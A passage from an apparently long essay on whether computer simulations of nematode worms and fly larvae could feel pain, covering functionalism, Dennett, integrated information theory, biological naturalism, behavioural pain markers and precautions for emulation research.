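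If simulating pain produces pain, as simulating a sum produces a sum, some strange consequences follow. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) traces functionalism about pain to Hilary Putnam's 1967 work and describes the cases Ned Block used against it in 1978. In one, a hundred billion people each play the part of one neuron and signal to one another by radio, together copying the organization of a human brain. Block thought it implausible that the crowd as a whole would have experiences.

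The worm has only 302 neurons, so 302 volunteers in a school hall could slowly simulate its response to detergent. Each would have a list of people to listen to and a rule for turning the numbers they heard into a number to call out. If worms feel pain and the simulation is detailed enough, a functionalist has to say that something in the hall is in pain, though none of the volunteers is. Many people find this absurd, but their reaction is weak evidence against it, because nobody has experience of crowds organized like nervous systems and it is also odd that 302 cells should feel anything.

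*Why Computers Can't Feel Pain* (Bishop, 2009) develops a different objection, which Putnam published in 1988 after he had turned against functionalism. A stone warming in the sun passes through a series of temperatures. We could pair eight successive temperatures with the eight rows of the table for the four-neuron worm and say that the stone had run the program. We can always find such a pairing, so if running a program were enough for pain, stones would always be in pain.

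The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the stone does not run the program, because anything that runs it must also respond correctly to other inputs. If we doubled the strength of the detergent, the later rows of the table would change, but nothing would make the stone's temperatures change to match. Bishop answered that what a system would have done in other circumstances should make no difference to what it feels now. Chalmers seems right about what it takes to run a program, since nobody could use the stone as a calculator. Bishop's answer is still awkward for anyone who thinks running the program is all there is to the feeling.

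### Dennett's pain program

Two years before Searle's paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already used the example of a simulated hurricane that gets nobody wet, but he drew a different lesson from it. In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), which he also included in *Brainstorms* (1981), he imagined trying to satisfy a sceptic about machine pain by improving a program step by step.

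In the first version, the user types that an anvil has fallen two feet onto the left foot of a person called S. The computer prints that S hops about on his right foot, screaming, with a tear in his eye. The sceptic says that this is only behaviour, so Dennett adds what happens inside S. S's nerve fibres fire, his heart speeds up, his attention wanders and he forms a memory of the pain. The sceptic says that these are only causes and effects. The next version prints that S has a pain in his left foot, and the one after that describes the pain as a dull pressure that starts to throb and becomes excruciating.

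The sceptic says that nothing in the computer is painful. Dennett agrees, and adds that a computer simulating a hurricane has no low air pressure inside it either. The program is a theory of pain in a form that makes predictions, and a sceptic has no reason to object to that. The circuit models of the worm and larva are programs of this kind. When the motor output of the four-neuron worm model fell below zero, the program produced a number that a reader could interpret as "the worm reverses".

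Dennett then turns the program into the control system of a robot. The robot now reports in the first person, with a typewriter that prints "Ouch! My thumb hurts." A flywheel makes it tremble. Dropping a plastic token that represents an anvil into a slot marked "thumb" counts as an injury, and a light marked "dull throb" flashes only when the robot also shows the other effects of a dull throb. The sceptic protests that calling something a dull throb doesn't make it one. Dennett answers that the sceptic has already accepted typing as speech and titanium legs as legs. He suggests that the sceptic had wanted all along for someone to make real pain, as Friedrich Wöhler made real urea in a laboratory in 1828.

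Whether anyone could build a robot that feels pain depends partly on what the word "pain" requires. Synthetic urea is urea, but a perfect chemical copy of Château Latour would not be Château Latour, because the wine has to come from a particular place. Dennett thinks our concept of pain is a bit like our concept of the wine, in that it is "ethical, social, and parochial", tied to soft flesh, the danger of death and what we owe one another. But he does not rely on this point, because the sceptic thinks the robot lacks more than the right origins. It also lacks, on the sceptic's view, something that happens in people when they are hurt.

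To find out what that something is, Dennett draws a flow chart of pain based on the physiology of his time. Signals from the nociceptors pass through a "gate" in the spinal cord, which other signals can partly close. Those that get through go both to older parts of the brain, which he links with the unpleasantness of pain, and to the cortex, which locates and identifies the pain. Other boxes represent attention, memory, belief, desire and speech, and an arrow shows pain disrupting thought.

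A fly larva could fill some of these boxes. It has nociceptors and a short route to the muscles, and its descending neuron SeIN128 inhibits the escape circuit, somewhat as signals from the human brain close the gate. It has no speech or cortex, and it is doubtful that it has anything like beliefs. Dennett thought that if animals without a neocortex feel pain, their pain must differ considerably from ours.

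The flow chart can explain cases that a behavioural theory cannot. In the 1940s, some doctors mistook curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles, for a general anaesthetic. Their patients lay still during surgery and later complained that they had felt every cut. The doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children, until a doctor tested the drug on himself. Dennett asks what we would say if surgeons also gave a drug that later erased the memory of the operation. The patients would never move or complain, yet most people would reject this as a substitute for anaesthesia. A functionalist can reject it too, because the patients' brains would be doing what brains in pain do.

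Morphine is more troubling, because patients who receive it after their pain has begun often say that the pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. We ordinarily believe both that pain is awful by its nature and that people can't be wrong about whether they are in pain. One of these beliefs must be false, since either pain doesn't have to be awful or these patients are wrong about being in pain. Dennett concludes that no theory could satisfy everything we believe about pain, and therefore that no computer could be built to fit such a theory. The fault is in our concept of pain, since no person's state could fit it either. He expected that a good physiological theory would eventually change what people found intuitive, that engineers could then in principle build a robot to match the theory, and that thoughtful people would not kick the robot.

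*The complex composition of pain* (2020), a SelfAwarePatterns blog post, contrasts Dennett with the philosopher Jennifer Corns, who would keep the word "pain" for everyday use but thinks it unhelpful in science and medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conflict within everyday use. People treat feeling a pain in the hand as perceiving some condition of the hand, much like seeing a bruise there, but they also treat the pain as an experience that exists only while someone has it. If pain is a condition of a body part, a worm simulation without a body could not have a pain in its nose, because it has no nose. The missing nose would matter less if pain is an experience.

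Dennett's diagnosis of confusion in the everyday word "pain" is persuasive, but the children under curare were in agony whatever we call it. The IASP definition requires unpleasantness, which removes the conflict over morphine. We can then ask whether a simulated larva has an unpleasant experience without that confusion getting in the way.

### Replacing a larva's neurons one at a time

Many functionalists rely on an argument that moves by small steps from an animal to a machine. The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) describes Harry, a well-disguised computer with limbs, whose internal organization parallels ours on different hardware. Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) argues that a machine organized like us in enough detail would have experiences like ours. Chalmers wrote about people, but the steps are easy to state for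 a larva.

1. Assume that a larva feels pain when a hot probe touches it.
2. Replace one of its nociceptors with a chip that receives the same signals and sends the same signals at the same times. The rest of the nervous system carries on as before, and the larva still rolls.
3. Do the same to the other nociceptors, then the Basins, A05q and the command neurons, Goro, and then the rest of the nerve cord and the brain, until no neurons are left.
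4. If the final larva feels nothing, its pain must have either vanished at one particular replacement or faded over many.
5. Chalmers finds both implausible, so he concludes that the pain is still there.

The argument requires replacing the brain with chips too, because replacing only the nociceptive neurons would show little. People hear with cochlear implants, which replace part of the ear's signalling, but nobody infers from this that a computer could hear.

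The fifth step works much better for people than for larvae. If a person's pain faded as chips replaced her neurons, she would eventually feel almost nothing while sincerely insisting that she was in agony, because the chips would produce the same words and thoughts as her neurons had. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. A larva makes no claims about its pain and, as far as anyone knows, has no beliefs about it, so its pain could fade without any such mistake. It would also be less strange for pain to disappear suddenly in a small animal. A worm has only 302 neurons, and some of them, such as RID, have effects that no other cell seems to have. It is therefore safer to establish a general principle about people first and then apply it to larvae.

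Some critics, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth in his 2026 essay *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, deny that a chip could have the same inputs and outputs as a neuron. Neurons may fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a chip that matched them exactly might need a metabolism too. In the larva, a chip replacing SeIN128 would have to release GABA, and chips replacing the Down-and-Back neurons would probably have to release neuropeptides. A functionalist can answer that a chip only has to match the effects that reach other cells, and that the argument concerns what would happen if someone made such a chip. This is reasonable, but the more effects a chip has to match, the more it resembles a living cell.

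Others accept the chips but reject the fifth step. They think experience could fade while behaviour, speech and thought stayed the same, because what a system does and what it feels depend on different things. Dennett had dismissed both kinds of objection in advance. He wrote that if a machine copy of a person felt nothing, it would have to be either because only organic materials could do the job, or because the chemistry mattered even though other materials did the job equally well. He called both claims vitalistic, comparing them to the old belief that living things contain a special force. Critics now offer reasons for each claim, so calling them vitalistic is no longer enough to dismiss them.

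Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to faithful copies. Replacing neurons one for one would not turn a living worm into Pechuk and colleagues' model, which merges pairs of neurons and omits most of the others, or a larva into the three equations in Ohyama and colleagues' model. Replacing all of a larva's neurons would also produce a larva full of chips that physically signal to one another, not a program. A functionalist needs a further step to get from thousands of interacting chips to one computer that calculates what they would do. Chalmers thinks this step preserves the experience because the computer's stored values change and depend on one another in the same pattern as the neurons. Other theorists think the experience would be lost at this step.

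### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, a physical system has experience to the extent that it acts on itself as a whole. The theory uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how strongly the system's present state constrains its past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. Elamrani describes Φ as quantified but not computable, and nobody can work out its exact value for a nervous system as large as a larva's.

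A simple example is two neurons, A and B, that excite each other. Cutting either connection stops the pair from doing what it did, so the two form a whole. In an ordinary computer, A and B would be two stored numbers. The processor reads B, calculates the new value of A and stores it, then does the same for B. The stored numbers never act on each other directly, and the circuits that do all the physical work would do the same kind of work for a weather forecast. The theory is about physical causes, so on this view calculating the pair's behaviour does not give the computer the pair's experience.

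*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues, 2024) compares small systems of simple on-off units with a basic computer that simulates them exactly. The computer does the same things as the systems it simulates, but according to integrated information theory their experiences differ. Findlay and colleagues argue that a computer could, for the same reason, simulate a person's behaviour, perhaps even by simulating the person's neurons, without having the person's experience.

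In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, Collins (2018) writes that integrated information theory "lends credence to substrate independence", by which he means that any two systems with equivalent information processing have the same experiences. Findlay and colleagues' result is a direct counterexample. Collins is right that the theory does not require living tissue. His own example is neuromorphic silicon chips, which have circuits laid out like neurons and might have a high Φ if they physically reproduced the larva's connections. But he also proposes running emulated insects on conventional supercomputers, and the theory implies that those emulations would lack the insect's experience.

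Under integrated information theory, a network in which signals travel only forward has a Φ of zero, so the chain from the worm's nociceptor to its muscles would feel nothing on its own, even if it were made of real neurons. The larva's brain is a better candidate for experience because it has many loops.

How much weight this deserves depends on the theory, which many researchers reject. Tononi derives the physical requirements for experience from features he takes to be self-evident, such as its unity, so anyone who doubts the derivation has little reason to accept the verdict on computers. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of the theory and of a rival, published tests of both. The consortium did not find the sustained synchronization in the back of the cortex that the theory's supporters had predicted while people were seeing something. Some of the theory's other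 predictions fit the results better. None of the tests addressed the theory's claim about computers, and it is hard to imagine one that could.

### Biological naturalism

In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, a view he calls biological naturalism, after Searle's view of the same name. He thinks that the brain constantly predicts the body's internal condition, such as its temperature and blood chemistry, and acts to keep it within the limits of survival, and that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels to the animal. The regulation extends down to single cells, which maintain themselves by rebuilding their own parts, so he sees no clean division in a brain between a program and the hardware that runs it.

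Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. He does not claim to have proved that machines can't be conscious. In the 2026 essay he returns to the storm example and argues that a simulation of a brain would be conscious only if consciousness were a kind of computation.

Biological naturalists have less reason than Key and colleagues to doubt that a living worm feels pain, since a worm has a metabolism and a body to keep alive, but more reason to doubt that any program does. Their argument is weakest where it infers what can have feelings from what feelings are for. Pain may well have evolved to keep living bodies intact, but wings also evolved in living bodies, and aeroplanes fly. A biological naturalist could reply that a simulated worm is more like a flight simulator, which doesn't fly. Bacteria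 also regulate themselves, and few people think they are ever in pain, so being alive is at most one of the requirements.

Suppose that a living larva does feel pain. The three views then have different implications for artificial versions of it.

| Version of the larva | Functionalism | Integrated information theory | Biological naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed program on an ordinary computer | Feels pain | Does not | Does not |
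| The same program controlling a robot | Feels pain | Does not | Very unlikely |
| Living body with a chip for every neuron | Feels pain | May feel pain, if the chips are connected as the neurons were | Doubtful |
| Larva that biologists assemble from living cells | Feels pain | Feels pain | Feels pain |

### What a burn damages

A simulated hot needle burns no real tissue when it touches a simulated worm. A whole-animal emulation could still include a score for the condition of its simulated body, as in the earlier example, so that the signal from ASH would at least depend on something it could represent.

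It is unclear whether a program like this describes an injury or contains one. Dennett raised the same question about a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, which answered questions about blocks and moved them around in a simulated world. When it put a cube on the table, it might have been describing the movement of a cube or moving an unusual kind of cube. Chalmers defends the second reading in his 2022 book *Reality+*, arguing that virtual objects are real digital objects that affect one another. A virtual burn would then be a real event that changes what the virtual worm can do, and the signal from ASH would be about something real.

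This could satisfy part of the evaluative account of why pain is unpleasant, because the signal would represent damage. It would still leave open the original question of whether the damage would be bad for anyone.

People can feel pain in limbs they no longer have, so the missing tissue is not decisive against the simulation either. Dennett cites research from 1962 which found that children who lost a limb before learning to use it rarely had phantom sensations, and that those who lost one just after birth never did. This would suggest that the brain has to learn about a limb by having one. But later researchers have described phantom limbs in some people born without the limb, so perhaps a nervous system can have an inner map of a body part that never existed. These people still have the rest of a living body, so the comparison with a program is imperfect.

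If the simulated larva controls a robot, and heat warps the robot's joints, the nociceptive signal tracks real damage instead of a virtual burn, and that damage would exist even if nobody interpreted the program. Searle argued that a robot body adds nothing to the mind. He imagined himself inside the robot, receiving symbols from its camera and sending out symbols that moved its arms, without knowing what any of them were for. The example is less convincing for pain than for understanding. If larvae feel pain, they do so even though none of their neurons knows what its signals are for.

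The robot's body would have to matter to its control system in the right way, which rules out the parking robot with the worm's wiring. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers build robots from soft, vulnerable materials full of sensors and make them regulate their own condition as living things do. They thought machines whose own survival was at stake might develop an equivalent of feeling.

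Biological naturalists would probably say that this robot is closer to a worm but still not close enough, because it does not continually rebuild itself. The fact that the robot can be switched off and on again does not distinguish it from all living things, since laboratories routinely freeze young *C. elegans* and thaw them years later. Restoring a simulated worm from a saved copy would undo its injury, but would not show that the injury was painless, since a burn can hurt even if it later heals completely.

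Like a simulated storm, a simulated metabolism can't settle the dispute between functionalists and Seth. A programmer could give the simulated worm an energy store that runs down, proteins that wear out and a risk of starving if it spends too long recovering. For a functionalist, this would be an improvement, because the injury signal would then compete with other needs and affect whether the worm survived in its simulated world. For Seth, the simulated metabolism would still release no energy and repair no cells.

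### How closely a copy must match

Bradley and Saad define an emulation as a computer system that mirrors the causal structure of a brain "to a selected level of detail". Weather forecasters choose the level of detail by checking their forecasts against the weather. Someone trying to copy a worm's pain can check the copy's behaviour against the worm's, but cannot directly check the pain.

Wiring alone is not enough, as Pechuk and colleagues' model showed, so the next level of detail is the electrical behaviour of each cell. Collins thinks an insect emulation should divide each neuron into many compartments and calculate the currents in each. He thinks integrate-and-fire neurons, like those in Jürgensen and colleagues' model of larval learning, are almost certainly too simple. He would also include changes in the strength of synapses, chemical signals and the influence of glia, the nervous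 system's supporting cells, but not individual molecules. The muscles could be cruder, since a simulated worm with springs for muscles moved like a worm.

Simulating this much detail might not take much computing power. Collins uses a figure of 1.2 million calculations per second to simulate one neuron, so an adult fly brain's 135,000 neurons would need about 1.6 × 10¹¹. His own estimate for the fly is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵, within reach of the fastest supercomputers of 2018, because he multiplies the figure for one neuron by the number of signals arriving at synapses each second, about a billion, instead of by the number of neurons. Dividing each neuron into compartments would raise the lower total. At the same rate, a worm's 302 neurons would need about 360 million calculations per second. A laptop could handle that even with a hundred compartments in each neuron, and the main obstacle is the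 lack of measurements.

Chalmers's principle requires a copy to match the original's organization in enough detail to determine everything the original can do. He thinks that in people this is roughly the level of neurons. In the worm it has to include chemical signals outside the synapses, such as the tyramine that makes a worm more cautious at a barrier. But the principle doesn't require simulating tyramine molecules, since a simulation that uses one number for the concentration near ASH might behave the same way.

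Seth and some others think that no such stopping point exists. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2025) that large-scale activity in the brain and the chemistry inside its cells continually shape each other, and that the need to save energy shapes both. On this view, a model that replaces the chemistry with a few averages leaves out part of the computation. This claim concerns behaviour as well as experience, so experiments can test it. If a simulated worm without molecular detail matched living worms in every test, anyone who still thought the molecules were necessary would have to say that they affect what the worm feels without affecting its behaviour.

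Functionalists also have trouble choosing how much detail to include in their definition of pain. If pain requires the exact organization of a worm, no other animal has it, but if it requires only detecting harm and moving away, the four-neuron worm has it. Dennett doubted that any level of detail would work. A grandfather clock, a digital watch and a sundial can all show ten o'clock without sharing any physical feature, and he saw no more reason to think that two people run the same program than that their brains are chemically identical. He proposed that two creatures share a belief if attributing that belief helps us predict what each will do. This is plausible for beliefs, but much less so for pain. A patient paralysed by curare was in agony whether or not attributing pain to the patient would have helped anyone predict anything.

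Even a very detailed simulation may not copy any particular animal. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulated human brain called Emma, whose settings begin as averages over thousands of volunteers' scans. At first her thinking is so incoherent that she can hardly be said to have beliefs, and her mind needs a huge amount of adjustment to work. A simulated larva today would also be a composite, because its wiring and its responses would come from different larvae of different ages. Chalmers's argument starts with one animal and replaces its parts, but a composite larva would have no such starting animal, even though it might roll away from a hot probe exactly as larvae do.

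## How a simulated animal could be tested for pain

If a larva rolls away from a hot probe, guards the burn and later avoids a smell that came before the burn, there is some reason to think that it felt something. The same behavior in a program is much weaker evidence of feeling, as is also the case with tests of open-ended learning.

### Why markers lose force in a model

A pain marker is a feature of an animal's behaviour or nervous system, such as guarding a wound, that researchers take as evidence of felt pain. It counts as evidence only if it is more likely in an animal that feels pain than in one that doesn't.

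Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.2 chance (odds of 1 to 4) that larvae feel pain, and that larvae would guard a burn with probability 0.9 if they felt pain and 0.3 if they didn't. Seeing them guard burns should triple her odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43. But if a programmer has written a rule that makes a simulated larva guard its burns, it will do so whether or not it feels anything, so watching it shouldn't change her estimate of whether it feels pain.

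Jonathan Birch, who wrote with Brown about trade-offs, and the philosopher Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. Modellers can also cause it unintentionally, by adjusting a model until its behaviour looks right. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated adult fly. They fed signals from the fly body's 148 sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random. A separate artificial neural network learned by trial and error to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into commands for the fly's legs, with real flies' movements as the target.

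The combination walked much as a fly does, although a worm's nervous system never controls legs. Brunton and colleagues call their model scientifically meaningless. They argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, because all the learning happened in the part they added. The editors of eLife, which published the study, judged the evidence for its basic claim solid but wanted more extensive analyses. The same method could probably teach a simulated larva to roll away from heat, but the rolling would not be evidence of what the larva felt.

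Animals and people share ancestors and much of their anatomy, so when an animal behaves like a person in pain, similar processes may well be responsible. Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, point out that machines share neither. They also criticize markers of consciousness based on comparing what people can do with and without awareness of a stimulus. Such an experiment may show that a person can't learn something without being aware of it, but a system with no awareness at all might still learn it in some other way.

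An emulated worm is a partial exception, as long as the wiring copied from the animal is what produces its behaviour.

### What the worm does to the usual markers

Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, doubts that many of the markers show pain even in living animals. She examines 14 criteria that researchers have used to argue that fish and other animals feel pain, and checks many against *C. elegans*. She assumes that the worm feels nothing, so a criterion it meets can't be enough to show pain.

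The worm does well on this list. It learns to avoid a smell paired with acid and remembers for up to 24 hours of its two- or three-week life. Heat and toxic metals set off stress responses in its body. It crosses a strip of copper to reach an attractive smell. Irvine cites evidence that a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid harm on its own, so this kind of learning doesn't even require a brain.

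In her summary, Irvine gives a clear "yes" to only one of the 14 criteria, which is learning to avoid a place where something harmful happened. Goldfish learned to avoid the parts of a tank where they received electric shocks, and remembered for at least 24 hours. Irvine thinks this requires a representation of space, whereas a worm avoiding a smell only has to move to where the smell is weaker.

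She makes a similar distinction about hermit crabs. Leaving a shell because of a shock may be a simple trade-off, and the position of the wires in the shells may explain an early result of this kind. She is more impressed by how crabs choose a shell. They examine a shell inside and out, combine sight and touch to judge its size, shape, strength and weight, and remember what they found for up to 40 minutes. She considers the complexity of this decision the best evidence that crabs feel pain, although choosing a shell has little to do with pain.

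She also explains why a marker can be useful in one animal and worthless in another. Laboratories score rats' pain from changes in their eyes, ears and whiskers. This works because everyone already accepts that rats feel pain, and the face changes along with the nociceptive signal. But a facial reflex is very poor evidence that an animal can feel pain at all. Someone who gave a simulated larva a "pain score" based on how fast it rolled would make the mistake of treating a reflex as evidence that it can feel pain.

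One objection is that Irvine assumes worms don't feel pain, which is the point in dispute. If they do, a marker isn't wrong just because worms meet it. She admits that the assumption may beg the question, but her argument doesn't need certainty. The less likely it is that worms feel pain, the weaker a marker is as evidence of pain if worms meet it. A more serious problem is that Gourgou and colleagues found that worms can learn a simple maze, which comes fairly close to her best marker.

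### Do markers count together?

Defenders of markers reply that no single marker was meant to be decisive. *Test for consciousness beyond consensus cases* proposes weighting several tests differently and combining them into a probability. In the larva example, three independent markers that each tripled the odds of pain would raise them from 1:4 to 27:4, a probability of 0.87.

The calculation works only if the markers are independent. In 2022, Crump, Birch and others proposed eight criteria for sentience in crabs and lobsters, and treated meeting three or more as a reason for increasing concern. Irvine's *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience* (2022) shows that the criteria overlap. For instance, three of the eight are having nociceptors, having brain regions that combine information from different senses, and having connections between the two, so any animal that meets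 the third also meets the first two.

Researchers disagree on how many criteria for sentience the worm meets. Irvine counts three, which would be "substantial evidence" of sentience, but concludes that the worm probably isn't sentient because it fails the more important ones, including the integration of different senses. Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, count five, including integration. They trace a trade-off between hunger and an unpleasant smell to two sensory neurons and three interneurons. Similar circuits exist in the human spinal cord and retina, which they say are neither necessary nor sufficient for experience, so they reject trade-offs as a criterion for worms. This is a good reason to doubt that the worm's trade-offs are evidence of sentience, but Brown and Birch argue that more complex trade-offs can still be good evidence.

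A programmer can easily make one variable in a model produce several markers. The aversive state A in the earlier example made a simulated worm eat less, learn more slowly and stop resting. Someone who counted these as three separate signs of distress would reach 0.87, when the evidence supported 0.43 at most. Arguably it supported nothing, because the programmer added A to produce those effects.

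### Dung's condition

The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks that the best tests for animals can also work for machines, as long as we exclude machines built to pass them. He compares such machines to hypotheses patched to fit a known result. Just as a hypothesis usually gains more support from predicting something new, a machine that unexpectedly passes a test gives better evidence than one designed with the test in mind.

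One test Dung recommends, which comes from Birch, looks for a group of abilities that awareness seems to improve in people, such as linking two events separated by a gap in time and quickly reversing a learned rule. Experimenters can keep people from becoming aware of a picture by showing another immediately after it, which is called masking. If masking also weakened the whole group of abilities in an animal, without affecting others, awareness would be a good explanation. Dung argues that the same result would be good, though not conclusive, evidence of consciousness in a machine that nobody had designed to produce it.

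His condition is useful for models of the worm and larva because we can apply it to each result separately. Pechuk and colleagues kept only the 667 sets of values that made their simulated worms avoid harm correctly, so correct avoidance isn't evidence of anything more. A simulated larva that learned to avoid a smell without being programmed to, as in the earlier example, would meet his condition.

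An emulation is still a difficult case for Dung. Its designers don't have any particular test in mind, but they want it to behave like the animal in every test. If they succeed, it will pass whatever the animal passes, and the accuracy of the copy is enough to explain why. The results would then show that the copy is accurate, but not whether it feels what the animal feels.

### Tests that only a model allows

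Simulated animals also allow some experiments that would be very hard or impossible in living ones. Researchers can read every variable at every moment, whereas they have to infer the activity of most living neurons from light or a few electrodes. They could check whether anything in the model outlasts the injury, or whether some cells predict the response of others, as Key and colleagues' theory requires. The results would be hard to interpret, because a worm model with a hundred compartments per neuron has 30,200 voltages and nothing in the model specifies what each one represents.

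Researchers can also delete any part of a simulated animal and repeat the same injury. Biologists already silence and activate neurons in living animals, but a simulation makes it possible to test deletions systematically. A worm has 302 neurons that could be deleted singly or in 45,451 pairs. According to Zalucki and colleagues, about 800 connections occur in every adult worm and about as many vary between individuals, so deleting connections one at a time would take roughly 1,600 runs. Collins suggests that experimenters could even switch off part of a simulated neuron.

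The most interesting deletions would remove a lasting aversive state but leave escape intact, which would show that the two depend on different parts of the model. Biologists would then have to repeat the important deletions in living worms, as Filipowicz and colleagues did with AUA and RMG, because a deletion in the model can only show how the model works.

Another test separates behaviour that the modellers fitted from behaviour that emerged. Before the experiment, they list every result they used to set the model's values, then stop adjusting the model. Only results not on the list count as emergent. They should also replace the animal's wiring with random wiring and fit the model again. If the random version does equally well, the animal's wiring doesn't explain the model's success, which is the lesson of the digital sphinx.

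### A simulated painkiller

If a drug that relieves pain in people makes an injured animal behave normally again, this proves little about whether the animal felt pain, as Irvine explains. Morphine makes worms less inclined to avoid harmful heat, but it acts on nociception, whether or not any feeling follows. Animals with nociceptors also seem to have built-in systems for reducing their activity. Worms, for example, use their own opioids to reduce their response to harm when food is present. Any animal with a nociceptive system will therefore probably respond to some painkiller.

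This test can be more precise in a model, because the experimenter can choose where the drug acts. Suppose a simulated worm reverses if its nociceptor's signal is above 5. The signal also raises the aversive state A, which halves every minute after the harm ends and lowers the feeding rate to 10 − A. The table shows the effects of a brief harm of strength 8 under two imaginary drugs.

| Drug | Signal | Reverses? | A after 1 minute | Feeding after 1 minute |
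|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| Halves the nociceptor's signal | 4 | No | 2 | 8 |
| Holds A at zero | 8 | Yes | 0 | 10 |

The drug that halves the signal weakens every response, as we would expect even if the worm were only a set of reflexes. The drug that holds A, the lasting state, at zero leaves the reflex intact but removes the lasting effect on feeding. This is somewhat like what some people report after taking morphine, that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. The second drug would have no effect on a worm model without a lasting state.

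In this example the result is trivial, because the programmer created A and then invented a drug to remove it. The test would be informative if biologists knew which receptors a real drug affected, the modellers changed only those receptors, and the lasting state disappeared while the reflex remained. Even then, the test would show that a painkiller relieved a central state in the model, and a sceptic could still deny that the model felt any relief.

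### What the three kinds of model have

The table below compares the models on the responses to injury discussed so far. "Present" means a published model of the worm or larva already shows the response, at least partly. "Buildable" means a programmer could add it using known methods. "Unknown" means nobody yet knows whether a faithful copy would show it without a programmer adding it.

| Feature | Circuit model | Plastic circuit model | Whole-animal emulation |
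|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Present | Present | Present in part, in models such as modWorm |
| Sensitization | Buildable, but this makes it a plastic model | Present for minutes, in Ghosh and colleagues' worm; buildable for a day-long burn | Unknown |
| Learning | Buildable, but this makes it a plastic model | Present, for smells | Unknown |
| Trade-offs | Buildable | Present, in Ghosh and colleagues' worm | Unknown |
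| Lasting aversive state | Buildable, but this makes it a plastic model | Buildable | Unknown |
| Self-monitoring | Buildable | Buildable | Unknown |

The emulation column has so many unknowns because nobody has finished an emulation. *What it's like to be a worm*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenWorm is still in progress after 15 years.

A programmer could add a crude version of nearly every feature marked "buildable" in an afternoon, so a long list of features in a circuit model is very weak evidence of pain. The entries marked "unknown" matter more because the modellers can't choose the outcome. Self-monitoring is the exception if Key and colleagues are right that larvae lack it, because an accurate copy of a larva would lack it too.

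### Putting numbers on the uncertainty

We can combine the uncertainties by multiplying. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, break up the question of whether AI systems could matter morally in a similar way. They ask whether consciousness is enough for moral importance, whether some computation is enough for consciousness, and whether AI systems will soon perform it. For a simulated worm or larva, the steps might have these credences, which are invented:

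- The living animal feels pain: 0.2.
- If so, the right computation is enough for pain: 0.4.
- If both are true, the model contains whatever matters: 0.1 for a circuit model and 0.6 for an emulation.

The chance that a circuit model feels pain is then 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.008, or just under 1%. For an emulation it is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048, or about 5%. Doubling any of the numbers doubles the result, so the number that could rise by the largest factor could raise the result most. The table shows the result if we became certain of one step and left the others unchanged.

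| Credences | Circuit model | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| The animal certainly feels pain | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Computation is certainly enough | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| The model certainly contains what matters | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The estimated probability that a circuit model feels pain depends most on what the model includes. For an emulation, it depends most on whether the animal itself feels pain, so we could learn more about an emulated larva from experiments on living larvae than from further work on the program. The tests described above mostly help with the last step, judging how closely a model matches the animal. None of them shows whether computation is enough for pain, and anyone who gives that zero probability because of a theory such as integrated information theory will get zero for every model on an ordinary computer.

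The method leaves out the possibility that the model feels pain although the animal doesn't, perhaps because a programmer added a monitor that larvae lack. If the chance of this were 0.01 whenever the animal felt nothing, it would add 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, to the estimate for a circuit model, doubling it. The steps may also depend on one another. Someone who becomes convinced that worms feel pain because very simple processing is enough for it should also become more confident that a circuit model feels pain.

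The result also doesn't account for how bad the pain would be or how many times the program runs. In a million runs of the emulation, the expected number with pain is 48,000. But the runs share the same program, so either nearly all of them involve pain or none do. The chance that any run involves pain is still only about one in twenty, but the harm would be very large if we wrongly assumed that none did.

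### What researchers could do meanwhile

In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposed that researchers assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original. They would therefore avoid doing to an emulated mouse what they would avoid doing to a real one, whether or not they believed the emulation suffers. He also suggested giving emulations simulated painkillers, which could work perfectly and have no side effects.

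Sandberg's rule would give an emulated worm or fly larva the same protection as a real one, which is almost none. Most laws on animal research don't cover these animals, and laboratories routinely burn larvae and kill worms' neurons with lasers. The rule also sets no minimum level of detail for a copy, so it could be applied even to Ohyama and colleagues' three equations.

A simulated painkiller would have to block pain and leave everything else, but nobody knows which part of the model pain depends on. The safest method is to block the nociceptors, which is almost the same as leaving out the harmful input. Researchers studying crawling or feeding can easily do that, but those studying injury can't. They could, however, stop a run as soon as the larva rolled if they didn't need to know what happened afterwards.

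A simulation could be uncomfortable even if it leaves out injury. An unfinished emulation with the wrong parameter values might be permanently in a disordered state that no living worm is ever in. If worms can feel bad at all, that state could be worse than contact with a drop of detergent.

In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch argues that we should take precautions proportionate to the risk when there is a realistic possibility that something is sentient. He thinks AI regulation should run ahead of current technology, because the technology may improve faster than laws can change. He lists emulating animal brains as one possible route to sentient machines. An emulation of a sentient animal would seem to qualify for precautions by his standard, because functionalism is a serious theory.

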